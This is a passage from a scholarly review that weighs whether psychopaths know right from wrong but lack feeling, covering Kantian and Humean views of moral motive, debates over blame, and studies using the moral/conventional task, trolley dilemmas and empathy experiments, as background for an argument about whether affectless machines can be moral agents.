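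If psychopaths behave badly because they lack empathy, other people who lack it should behave badly too. *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (Kennett, 2002) tests this prediction on the case of autism. Psychologists have described a lack of empathy as a critical impairment in autism, yet autistic people do not seem to be amoral in the way psychopaths are, and many take great care to do the right thing. After examining the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people, Kennett concludes that Kant gave a better account of moral agency than Hume. On this view, the core moral motive is respect for reasons and duties, which a person can have without easily sharing other people's feelings.

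The objection to Kennett's argument is that autism mainly affects cognitive empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to read what others feel, but they are distressed once they know that someone is suffering. Psychopaths have roughly the reverse profile. Autistic people, the conscientious group in her comparison, therefore have more affective empathy than psychopaths, as a follower of Hume would predict, so the comparison could count against her.

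*Autism and Sociopathy*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, offers two possible explanations of the difference between autistic people and sociopaths. One is that the groups understand morality equally well, but autistic people are better motivated because they have internalised Kantian rules. The other is that the groups have similar empathetic responses, but only autistic people understand that some obligations are more than conventions. If autistic people do share others' distress, the second explanation fails, and the first loses much of its point because they would also have an ordinary sympathetic motive.

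Kennett is partly right, because a sense of obligation can make up for something that sympathy does not provide. If a woman feels for others only once she has noticed their distress, she cannot rely on sympathy to prompt her to look for it. She may still make a habit of asking her friends how they are because she thinks she owes it to them. But her sense of obligation may itself be something she feels, and the comparison with autism cannot rule this out, because autistic people have emotions.

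In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Kant described sympathetic people who take "an inner gratification in spreading joy around them" (quoted in Talbert 2021, *Psychopaths and Symmetry*). He considered their conduct amiable but without moral worth, because they do not act from duty. He then imagined a man of cold temperament who is indifferent to other people's sufferings, perhaps because he bears his own so patiently that he expects the same of everyone. This man helps those in need anyway because he ought to, and Kant thought that his help did have moral worth.

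Kant's cold man is as indifferent to others as a psychopath but behaves like a good person. If such a person is possible, moral motivation does not depend on affective empathy. But even on Kant's account he has some feeling, because he does his duty for its own sake, out of respect for the moral law, and Kant called this respect a feeling produced by reason. Kant thought the feeling follows from recognising a duty, whereas Hume's followers think that people recognise duties because they already have certain feelings.

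Kant added, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, that a being without any sensibility would not feel respect for the law, because it would have no inclinations standing in the law's way. He was thinking of God, and he evidently believed that a moral being could lack feelings. A Kantian who wanted to say the same of a machine would first have to show that it had practical reason of its own. A thought experiment cannot settle whether any human being resembles the cold man.

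### Who deserves blame

Véliz and others conclude that a machine without feelings is not a moral agent and cannot be to blame for what it does. Philosophers have debated for decades whether the same is true of psychopaths, a debate that can draw on real court cases.

Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders because blame should depend on what a person takes himself to be doing. He thinks it is worse to recognise a moral reason against an act and ignore it than never to register the reason. Psychopaths know that their victims will suffer, but on Levy's reading they do not see this as a moral reason against the act, only that local rules forbid it. He imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks a local rule by failing to help hunt down a runaway slave. The man deserves no condemnation for this. When he later breaks a genuine moral rule, the situation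 looks the same to him, so Levy thinks his ignorance excuses him again. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because a person who refuses to hunt a slave has done nothing that needs an excuse.

Levy also argues that many psychopaths have a poor grasp of what a person is. He relies on the view that killing a person is worse than killing most animals because it ends a life that someone was planning and shaping. He thinks that understanding this requires the ability to project oneself into one's own past and future, and he cites evidence that psychopaths do this badly. One psychopath said that he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. However, Levy concedes that psychopaths with successful careers, the group Nerantzi compares with AI, seem to manage long-term plans, so the excuse may not cover them.

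The philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes the opposing view. He wrote that a person who cannot see why injuring someone should count against an act "still holds that this doesn't count against it". Talbert defends this view. A psychopath who robs a shop because he wants a beer is weighing reasons, and he has judged that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason to hold back. The shopkeeper can resent that judgement, even if the robber cannot think about it in moral terms.

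Gary Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops is a problem for Scanlon's view. Psychlops can judge only that something is tasty and that a certain action would get it. When it eats a man, it "judges" in a thin sense that his death does not matter, but it is ferocious, like a shark, rather than malicious. Watson and Talbert think psychopaths are different, because they live among other people as colleagues and relatives and can set themselves against someone's interests simply because they are that person's interests. Watson therefore calls psychopaths cruel, but he doesn't hold them accountable, because they are incapable of the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose. Dana Nelkin argues that they are not even cruel, because cruelty, like kindness, requires understanding why other people's interests matter.

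Talbert's strongest argument compares a psychopath with an ordinary thoughtless man. Suppose that each injures a stranger to get what he wants, without stopping to ask whether he is justified. The ordinary man could have seen that the act was wrong, but the psychopath could not. They had the same thoughts and did the same thing, so Talbert asks why an ability that the ordinary man never used should make him the only one worth resenting. If only people who knowingly reject a moral claim deserve serious blame, then most thoughtless wrongdoers don't deserve it either.

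Levy's side can reply that the ability matters because it was fair to expect the ordinary man to use it. How convincing this is depends on what blame is for. Nerantzi observes that philosophers who excuse psychopaths usually treat blame as a burden, unfair to impose on someone who could not have done better, while Scanlon's followers treat it as a demand that the person justify what he did. Psychopaths can answer that demand, even if they answer it badly.

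David Shoemaker infers from psychopaths' lack of emotion that they are insensitive to moral reasons, and from this that they are not criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, argues that Shoemaker either shifts between different meanings of his terms or makes claims that the evidence contradicts. The shift in meaning matters because, if being insensitive to moral reasons only means being emotionally unmoved by them, any offender who doesn't care about his victims has an excuse.

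In Prokopton's *Interview with Heidi L. Maibom* (2024), Maibom says responsibility need not be all or nothing, so people might excuse a psychopath's everyday nastiness and still hold him accountable for seriously harming someone. She also mentions recent autobiographies by self-proclaimed psychopaths who say they have learnt not to do certain things that others regard as wrong. If their accounts are true, which is not a safe assumption with psychopaths, a person with weak moral emotion can still learn restraint.

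Nerantzi asks people to apply the same standard to psychopaths and AI. Criminal courts hold psychopaths responsible because legal responsibility depends on whether a defendant knew what he was doing and could choose, not on what he felt. Most writers on AI deny that machines can be responsible, partly because machines lack moral emotions. Nerantzi argues that if this lack excuses machines, it also excuses psychopaths, and lawmakers should extend the insanity defence to emotional impairments. If it does not excuse psychopaths, it cannot by itself excuse machines. She thinks the choice reveals what people want from criminal law, which might be to judge truthfully who is blameworthy or to maintain social cooperation.

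Nerantzi's demand is reasonable but easy to meet. Writers who deny that machines are responsible usually also mention consciousness, sentience and autonomy, all of which psychopaths have. Someone can therefore consistently blame psychopaths but not machines, as long as the lack of moral emotions is not their only reason for excusing machines. Nerantzi accepts that such differences might justify separate treatment. Punishment is an obvious example, because a psychopath can suffer in prison and a system that feels nothing cannot.

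### What each position removes

The argument assumes that psychopaths show what intelligence is like without affect. Maibom's account of practical reasoning would defeat this premise, because if psychopaths also plan badly and lose track of what matters, their intelligence is not intact. Sackris challenges the same premise by denying that anyone could lose moral judgement and keep their other mental abilities. Nichols does not challenge the argument's premises. He gives the best support for one of them, that moral motivation depends on affect, but only for human beings. Coates, though a rationalist, does not reject that premise either.

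Kennett's and Kant's human cases would refute the premise that moral motivation depends on affect if "affect" meant only sympathy. But "affect" covers every kind of feeling, including respect for duty, so those cases are compatible with the premise. Only Kant's remark about a being without sensibility counts against it. Externalists hold that a desire must supply the motive, so they can reject the premise if they agree with Semler that a desire need not be felt.

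An internalist who says that psychopaths use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, can accept every premise of the argument but has to describe the psychopath differently. On this view, the psychopath makes no moral judgements, so his case cannot show that moral judgement without feeling fails to motivate. The question about a machine would then be whether it makes moral judgements at all.

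Levy, Talbert and Nerantzi argue about blame. Their positions refute none of the argument's premises, and none challenges the premise that AI systems have no affect. Levy's reasoning would excuse a machine that knew moral rules only as other people's customs. Talbert's would let people blame a machine for its judgements about reasons if its life among people were rich enough to distinguish it from Psychlops.

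## Tests of whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Asking psychopaths which acts are forbidden will not reveal whether they use "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, because they can learn the rules like anyone else. Psychologists needed a question that someone who knew the rules could still answer incorrectly, and they borrowed one from research on young children.

### The moral/conventional task

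In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that small children do not think of all rules in the same way. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that children under about six call an act wrong simply because adults punish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel took from moral philosophers the ideas that a moral rule holds everywhere and that nobody in charge can cancel it, and he turned them into interview questions. The interviewer describes a child who hits another child for no reason, then a child who talks in class without raising a hand, and asks about each:

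1. Was it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher said it was allowed?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why is it wrong?

Some versions also ask how serious the act is. By age four, most children say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts, but that talking out of turn is wrong only if there is a rule against it. Psychologists call the judgement about hitting "authority-independent".

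In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported giving a version of this task to 20 offenders of normal intelligence, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The ten who were not psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the ten psychopaths gave the same answers about both kinds of act. Philosophers have since cited these ten men's answers as evidence that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts.

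The psychopaths' answers were odd, however. Someone who sees all rules as conventions should say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair's psychopaths instead tended to say that no breach was acceptable even with permission, including talking in class.

Blair attributed this to the setting. As Levy explains, the men were in custody and hoped for early release, so they had a reason to show that they now took every rule seriously. The ten other offenders were also in custody and still told the two kinds of act apart, which suggests that the psychopaths either lied more or did not know which answer would sound sensible. But it is hard to treat the answers both as insincere and as evidence of what the men believed. Some philosophers take the answers as sincere and conclude that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

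Impulsiveness may also explain some wrong answers. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that people who tend to go with their first thought are more likely than others to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a society that had agreed to allow it. To answer correctly, a person has to imagine a society with a different rule and reason from there, which impulsive people, including many psychopaths, may not bother to do.

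Blair reported a similar failure in 1997 among children with psychopathic tendencies. But *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) notes that the children erred in the opposite direction, calling most acts permissible. The paper adds that it is unclear why a lack of emotion would make children too lenient and adults too strict. Differences in how well people manage their image might explain it. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* describes research that found a broader range of abnormalities in the moral reasoning of psychopathic juveniles than other studies had found in adults. The researchers suggest that the adults may have matured, or may simply have become better at presenting themselves well.

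### Removing the reason to look good

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the test format so that offenders could not condemn every act to look reformed. They gave 109 incarcerated offenders a list of acts, told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out that half.

In this version, offenders' total PCL-R scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This is weaker than concluding that they do know, but the sample was more than five times the size of Blair's.

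In the same study, according to Levy, intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the offenders' answers. Scores on one part of the checklist were also related to performance. Researchers now often divide the PCL-R's two factors into four smaller groups of items, called facets. The affective facet consists of the three items about missing feeling and a fourth for refusal to accept responsibility, and offenders who scored high on it did worse at the task. The total score may therefore have hidden a link between missing feeling and poor performance, which is the link that matters to the artificial psychopath argument.

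Levy also objects that the new format changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought. In Levy's reading, Aharoni and colleagues asked them to predict which acts most people would call wrong regardless of the rules, and told them how many there were. An intelligent offender can do this by noticing how others use moral words, much as a language model might after reading arguments about right and wrong. This would explain why intelligence mattered so much. When intelligence was not enough, Levy suggests, the men had to rely on their own reactions, and those with the least feeling did worst.

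Levy's explanation fits the results, but he proposed it after seeing them, and intelligence helps people on most tests that involve reading and sorting. His objection does identify a real dilemma for researchers, because a prisoner asked for his own opinion has a reason to lie, while one asked about other people's opinions can answer correctly without sharing them. Levy also describes a study of young people in which those high in psychopathy could identify the moral wrongs but could not reliably say which acts would remain wrong if an authority allowed them. They seem to have learned which acts are moral wrongs without grasping one of the reasons those acts count as moral wrongs.

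### Doubts about the task itself

All of this assumes that the task detects moral judgements. The task treats a moral wrong as serious, harmful, independent of authority and wrong everywhere. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and others have argued that it doesn't detect moral judgements, because these features do not always occur together. Pinching someone hurts them but is surely less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, which breaks a traffic rule. A boxer can give someone permission to punch him, although the rule against punching people is a moral one. Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues found that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away.

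Seriousness is a particular problem, because the hitting stories describe worse behaviour than the classroom stories. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched the stories for seriousness, ordinary children no longer distinguished the two kinds of act. David Shoemaker uses this result against Blair, whose version of the task relied heavily on ratings of seriousness. Cima and colleagues add that Blair gave grown men stories written for children.

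Turiel's supporters can reply that most people still show a clear pattern in clear cases, so a group of adults who do not show it must differ in some way. That is reasonable, but the difference could lie in seriousness ratings, reflection, honesty or moral understanding, and the task cannot show which. Passing the task does not prove that someone has moral concepts, nor does failing it prove that they lack them if ordinary people's answers vary in all these ways.

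### Sacrificing one person to save several

A second line of research uses stories in which someone can save several lives by killing one person. In the best-known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch but not pushing the man, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved. Researchers call the first kind of dilemma impersonal and the second personal. They call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their results.

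A popular explanation is that people feel an emotional aversion to pushing a man to his death but not to pulling a switch. If so, psychopaths should be more willing than others to push.

Cima and colleagues compared the moral judgements of 14 psychopaths from a forensic psychiatric centre in the Netherlands with those of 23 other offenders from the same centre and 35 men from the general population. Each man answered 21 dilemmas, 14 of them personal. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal dilemmas, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. The psychopaths also scored about the same as the others on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how important it is not to steal. In a laboratory stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

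From this, Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right and wrong "but simply don't care". But their results are less clear. On the 11 personal dilemmas where the sacrifice would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes to it more often than the comparison groups in eight, and by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of those. Answers varied so much within each group that these gaps could be due to chance. With 14 men in one group and 35 in the other, researchers can expect to detect only large differences, of roughly nine-tenths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), so a moderate difference would probably have gone unnoticed.

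Other researchers did find differences. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported in 2011 that students who described themselves as more psychopathic gave more utilitarian answers. In 2012 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested prisoners, and Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld summarise the results in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016). Psychopathic prisoners gave more utilitarian answers to the impersonal dilemmas. On the personal ones, the difference was clearest among psychopaths with little anxiety. Many researchers think that low-anxiety psychopaths have the emotional deficit in its purest form, while anxious ones may behave badly for other reasons. If so, a study that mixes the two types could easily miss a real effect.

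Some of the disagreement might come from the wording of the questions. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 French students two questions about each of ten dilemmas. In one dilemma, poisonous fumes are about to reach 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is asleep. The students said whether diverting the fumes was acceptable (a judgement) and whether they would do it (a choice). Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

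This is weak evidence of a gap between knowing and caring. The students were not psychopaths, and 91 of the 102 were women. The link between total psychopathy scores and choices was only just statistically significant, though the link with callous and manipulative traits was somewhat stronger. Tassy and colleagues found a significant effect for choice and none for judgement, but that does not show that the two effects differ.

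Tassy and colleagues also suggested that their distinction explains why Cima's team found no difference, on the assumption that Cima's participants had judged whether each act was moral. But Cima's team reports asking "Would you X?", and by Tassy's account that wording should have revealed a difference. It also means that the study asked psychopaths what they would do, although its title says that they know right from wrong.

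### What the answers mean

Even a clear difference on these dilemmas would be hard to interpret, because thoughtful people disagree about the answers. Many moral philosophers would agree with someone who says he would push the man, so that answer does not mean he has failed a test of right and wrong.

Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that a utilitarian answer, such as sacrificing one person to save five, can come from caring a lot about the five or from caring little about the one. They think the second is far more likely in psychopaths. The utilitarian option in most dilemmas also requires acting, so a person who is just quick to act will look utilitarian.

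Each dilemma has four versions, which separate motives that the ordinary trolley problem cannot distinguish. In one, a hospital director can stop a deadly virus from spreading only by giving a volunteer a medicine that will kill her. In another, the virus causes nothing worse than stomach cramps. The other two versions reverse the roles of action and inaction, so that saving the volunteer requires taking her out of quarantine, which risks spreading the virus. A person who cares about results will change his answer with the severity of the virus. A person who cares about the norm against killing will refuse to give the medicine and approve of taking her out of quarantine, however severe the virus is. Someone who just prefers to act will approve of acting in all four versions.

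Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that the psychopaths judged accidental harms more permissible. Suppose a woman puts what she thinks is sugar in a friend's coffee, and it turns out to be poison. Most people feel there is something bad about what she did, though she meant no harm. The psychopaths were more forgiving, possibly because the victim's suffering had less effect on them. But their view is not obviously mistaken, since a defence lawyer might share it, and it is hard to call it ignorance of right and wrong.

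Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, looked for a problem specific to judgments about emotional distress. They suspected that psychopaths fail to register such distress, and that most tests miss this because they ask about physical harm, which psychopaths can condemn from general knowledge. In their first study, 40 students and local people rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, such as "You better watch your back." People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35). Psychopathy had no significant link with how much weight people gave to physical harm on a separate questionnaire.

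The two questionnaires were quite different, so Cardinale and Marsh then wrote eight stories in four versions each, in which the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgements about causing fear but had little effect on judgements about physical harm. In a third study, people who were more tolerant of causing fear also reported more aggression aimed at getting something. The samples were small and consisted largely of young women with no criminal history, so the result needs repeating with prisoners. But it fits a remark Cardinale and Marsh quote from a psychopathic sex offender, who was asked about his victims' fear and said, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." A man who thinks that has misunderstood what he did to his victims, whether or not understanding it would have made him care.

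### How large the difference is

Results from individual studies vary widely. Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. These included the sacrificial dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning based on Kohlberg's theory, in which the reasons matter more than the answer. In the best-known test story, a man called Heinz could steal a drug to save his dying wife. A person who worries mainly about prison scores low, and one who appeals to the value of human life or the importance of law scores high, whatever they think Heinz should do.

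Studies of moral reasoning disagreed as much as the dilemma studies did. One team found that psychopathic people gave more weight to self-interest, two others found no significant link, and a 1977 study found that psychopaths reasoned at a higher level than other people.

Across the studies, the weighted average correlation was 0.16 between psychopathy and unusual decisions in the dilemmas, and 0.10 between psychopathy and less advanced moral reasoning. Both were statistically significant, but with thousands of participants that means only that they are probably not zero. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and one of 0.10 for 1 per cent. If half of a large group were high in psychopathy and half of all the answers were unusual, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that 58 per cent of the high scorers gave the unusual answer, against 42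 per cent of the low scorers. At 0.10, the figures would be 55 and 45. Nobody could identify a psychopath from such answers, and if psychopaths could not tell right from wrong, we would expect a far larger gap.

The true correlations may still be somewhat larger than the measured ones, because the dilemmas measure moral judgment imprecisely. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017), 191 students answered a set of dilemmas. Their answers to the ten personal dilemmas had a reliability of only 0.43, while psychologists usually want at least 0.7. Random error of that size would shrink a true correlation of 0.25 to about 0.16, even if the researchers had measured psychopathy perfectly. Few students have extreme psychopathy scores, which tends to weaken correlations further.

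Some measures of psychopathy may exaggerate its link with poor moral judgment. The PCL-R gives points for juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record, so it partly counts immoral conduct as a symptom. Partly for this reason, Marshall's team used self-report questionnaires in the student study and split psychopathy into its component traits. The strongest link they found was a correlation of -0.29 between callous and manipulative traits and advanced moral reasoning. They found almost no consistent links for the dilemmas. These results don't independently support the combined figures, because the 2016 analysis already included the same data.

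The combined analysis also leaves out the moral/conventional task, so its small correlations cannot settle the dispute between Blair and Aharoni.

Splitting psychopathy into parts may matter more than adding participants. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) tested 60 male offenders in German prisons and forensic hospitals, half of whom scored 25 or more on the PCL-R. The men rated how acceptable each sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it. In some conditions they also saw pictures of emotional faces, and either guessed the victim's sex or named the emotion they had probably caused. The total PCL-R score did not predict the men's decisions, but its four facets did, in different directions depending on the condition, and opposing effects cancel out in a total score. Testing four facets across several conditions in 60 men creates many chances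 for a false positive, so this particular pattern may not hold up. The general point does fit the forced-choice study, in which offenders' affective scores mattered although their totals did not.

### Whether they know and do not care

The tests bear mostly on the first half of the claim that psychopaths "know but do not care". Psychopaths evidently know which acts other people condemn, and on average their answers to moral questions differ only slightly from everyone else's. This rules out the old view that psychopaths are blind to morality, but not the subtler failures described by Levy and by Cardinale and Marsh, in which a psychopath knows that an act is wrong but misses part of the reason, such as how bad it is to be terrified.

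The evidence about caring is much weaker, since few of these studies measured it. Cima and colleagues recorded a flat response to stress, but the men's response to their own stress is little evidence of how much they care about others. The best evidence comes from questionnaires about which considerations matter to people's moral judgements. In a large online sample and again among offenders, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm and fairness. Other researchers found that such people gave less weight to every consideration on the list, including loyalty and purity. Marshall and colleagues compare these differences to differences in taste and do not treat them as errors.

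Psychopaths' normal moral judgement and terrible behaviour are usually taken as evidence that they do not care about right and wrong, but other offenders show the same combination. In the Dutch study, 35 per cent of the non-psychopathic offenders had committed murder and 48 per cent a sexual offence, compared with 29 and 36 per cent of the psychopaths, and both groups gave ordinary answers to the dilemmas. If ordinary judgement plus a serious crime proved indifference, all these men would be indifferent, including those who felt terrible afterwards. Some psychopaths may care a little but fail to stop themselves, and Cima and colleagues mention poor inhibition as part of psychopathy.

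These studies neither establish nor rule out the reasonable hypothesis that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. To establish it, researchers would have to ask psychopaths about an act, observe whether they commit it when they have the chance, and determine whether indifference or loss of control explains what they do. Cardinale and Marsh came closest by linking people's judgements to their aggression, but they measured aggression with a questionnaire.

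## Experiments on what psychopaths feel and notice

A person can correctly say that an act is wrong and still lack whatever stops other people from committing it. To find out what that might be, psychologists have measured how psychopathic prisoners react before an electric shock, scanned their brains while they watched people in pain, and had them play simple games for money. These experiments bear on the premise that psychopaths show what intelligence is like without affect, which can only be true if psychopaths feel little or nothing. Cleckley came close to believing this. Most theories that researchers now test concern something narrower, such as fear, the response to other people's distress, or what a person notices while pursuing a goal.

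### Blair's brake on violence

James Blair, who first gave psychopaths the moral/conventional task, also has one of the best-known theories of psychopathy. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath* describes his original version, in which psychopaths have a fault in an innate "violence inhibition mechanism" that people share with many other mammals. This mechanism normally makes an attacker stop when the victim shows signs of distress.

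In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair later explained how the brake might develop. If a child hits another child and finds the crying unpleasant, the child comes to associate hitting with that feeling, much as a rat comes to fear a tone that precedes a shock. Blair thinks children learn this better from the victim's distress than from a smack, because the distress is there every time. A parent is often somewhere else, and a smacked child may only learn to fear the parent. Blair places this learning in the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps to attach good or bad value to things, and he proposes that it works poorly in psychopaths from early in life. On his account, they can still learn that hitting hurts people, but they don't acquire the aversion to doing it.

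Several findings fit the theory. Psychopaths' bodies respond less to sad and fearful faces, and children with psychopathic tendencies are worse at recognising those expressions. Most people identify an emotional word such as "murder" faster than a neutral one, but psychopaths do not. When an experimenter counts down to an electric shock, other prisoners sweat more as it gets closer, but psychopaths respond less, and only shortly before the shock. Parents who encourage empathy tend to have better-behaved children, but Blair cites research in which this kind of parenting made no difference to the behaviour of children with the emotional problems of psychopathy.

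In the countdown experiment the shock is to the prisoner himself, so the weakness cannot be only a lack of sympathy. In Blair's account, psychopaths learn badly from unpleasant things in general, including other people's distress, but they are far from emotionless. In research he describes, psychopathic adults understood what makes people happy, sad or embarrassed, and had trouble only with guilt.

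Lacking an inhibition against violence doesn't explain why someone attacks. According to Metapsychology, Blair later argued that psychopaths use violence to get what they want when they have no more acceptable way to get it, so their intelligence and social position help determine whether they become violent.

### Learning from reward and punishment

Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested how well 19 psychopaths and 21 comparison participants learned from gains and losses. Eight numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each, and participants could press a key or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Participants had to learn by trial and error which numbers to leave alone. Psychologists call pressing for a losing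 number a passive avoidance error, because doing nothing would have avoided the loss.

The psychopaths made more of these errors. Both groups did better with the numbers that carried bigger prizes, so the psychopaths were clearly interested in winning. The comparison group was also influenced by how much they lost on a number, but the size of the loss had no reliable effect on the psychopaths. A person like this would quickly learn what brings rewards but be slow to learn what to avoid, which sounds much like the people Cleckley described.

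The result is less secure than its fame suggests. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* reports a repeat of the task with three groups: violent offenders with both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, violent offenders with the disorder but not psychopathy, and men who had committed no offences. Both groups of offenders tended to make more errors than the non-offenders, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The size of the loss had no significant effect on errors, and the groups did not differ in this. The analysis included about 65 people, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, the repeat does not support the idea that psychopaths are unusually indifferent to the size of a loss.

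### Newman's theory of attention

The American psychologist Joseph Newman explains the errors differently. He thinks that psychopaths can respond to punishment but stop noticing it once they are pursuing something else. For *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, he and David Kosson had 60 male prisoners play a similar game for money. In one condition the men could win or lose money. In the other, the only goal was to avoid losing it. The psychopaths made more passive avoidance errors than the other prisoners in the first condition but did as well as them in the second. If they had simply been unable to learn from punishment, they should have done badly in both.

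*Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology*, a chapter from Newman's side of the debate, extends the idea to emotion. It treats selective attention as a single control that can strengthen or suppress thoughts, feelings and actions. On this view, a psychopath may seem unfeeling because he isn't attending to the thing that would make him feel. For example, a robber concentrating on the till might not take in the cashier's face.

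Blair's experiment cannot decide between the two theories, because the participants were always trying to win points while they learned which numbers to avoid. His *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (2005) reviews both theories and two others, which attribute psychopathy to frontal lobe problems and to a lack of fear. Newman and Blair disagree mainly about what the robber would feel if he did look at the cashier. Newman would expect him to feel something, and Blair would expect him to feel much less.

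Both theories could be partly right. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants looked at images and heard a loud noise 50, 700 or 4,500 milliseconds after each one appeared. The researchers used a phone camera to measure how hard people blinked, and also recorded their brain waves, to track changes in attention and emotion. They found support for both theories, because different psychopathic traits went with different responses. Psychopathy may therefore have no single explanation.

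### Taking another person's point of view

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel "theory of mind", and it largely overlaps with cognitive empathy. Psychopaths are usually thought to be good at it and to use it to manipulate people. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse. The average correlation was -0.126, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. In prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was -0.107 and not statistically significant. So the usual view is roughly right that psychopaths can read people, but there is no sign that they do it better than anyone else.

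Most of these tests require a person to think about someone else's mind. Drayton and colleagues (2018) studied what psychopaths do when they aren't told to. They recruited and screened 106 male offenders from a high-security prison. The men they tested saw pictures of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which the figure could not see. On some trials the men had to judge how many dots they saw themselves, and on others how many the figure saw.

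People are slower at this when the two numbers differ. Their own view slows them when they report the figure's and, more surprisingly, the figure's view slows them when they report only their own, as if they could not help seeing the room from the figure's position. Psychologists call this second effect altercentric interference. In Drayton's sample, men with high psychopathy scores were as distracted by their own view as the other prisoners were, but the higher a man's score, the less the figure's view distracted him. Men who showed less altercentric interference also tended to have more assault charges.

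Drayton's team concluded that psychopaths can deliberately take someone else's point of view but are less inclined to do it automatically. They suggested that this cognitive deficit could underlie callous behaviour that researchers had usually attributed to missing emotion. A delay in counting dots is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A figure facing a wall also draws the eye to that wall, as an arrow would, so the men with high scores may simply have been better at ignoring a distraction, which would fit Newman's theory. The link with assault charges is only a correlation, so it would not show which came first even if the task measured what Drayton's team thought it did.

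### Feeling pain on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar gap between what psychopaths do spontaneously and what they do when asked, in their response to other people's pain. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and a control group. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* explains that participants first watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, and that Meffert asked them to watch as they would a favourite film. Later she asked them to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, to find the brain areas that respond when a person experiences the touch himself.

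When the psychopaths only watched, those areas responded less than they did in the control group. When they tried to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. The University of Groningen (2013) suggested that therapists might teach psychopaths to use the capacity for empathy they already have instead of trying to increase it. It added that nobody yet knew whether psychopaths switch their empathy on and off to suit the occasion outside the scanner.

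A much larger study from the same year is evidence against taking this to mean that psychopaths can feel for others whenever they like. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The prisoners looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. The psychopaths responded much as other people do when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined someone else's. Meffert's psychopaths may have been trying harder, or moving clips of hands may be easier to respond to than still pictures. Meffert's result could also be due to chance, since that study had only 18 psychopaths.

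Neither team observed whether anyone felt anything, and more activity in these brain areas is at best indirect evidence of feeling. The research review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* notes a related problem with work on adolescents with serious conduct problems and callous traits, who had weaker amygdala responses while working out how cartoon characters felt. The researchers averaged the response over the whole trial, so the weakness could have come from the adolescents' first reaction to the picture or from their reasoning about it.

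Groat and Shane attribute such mixed results to motivation, arguing that people with psychopathic traits can attend to emotional things but are chronically unmotivated to do so. This would explain why an experimenter's request makes a difference. It would also mean that the psychopath's indifference is closer to a habit or a preference than to a missing sense.

### How large the deficit is

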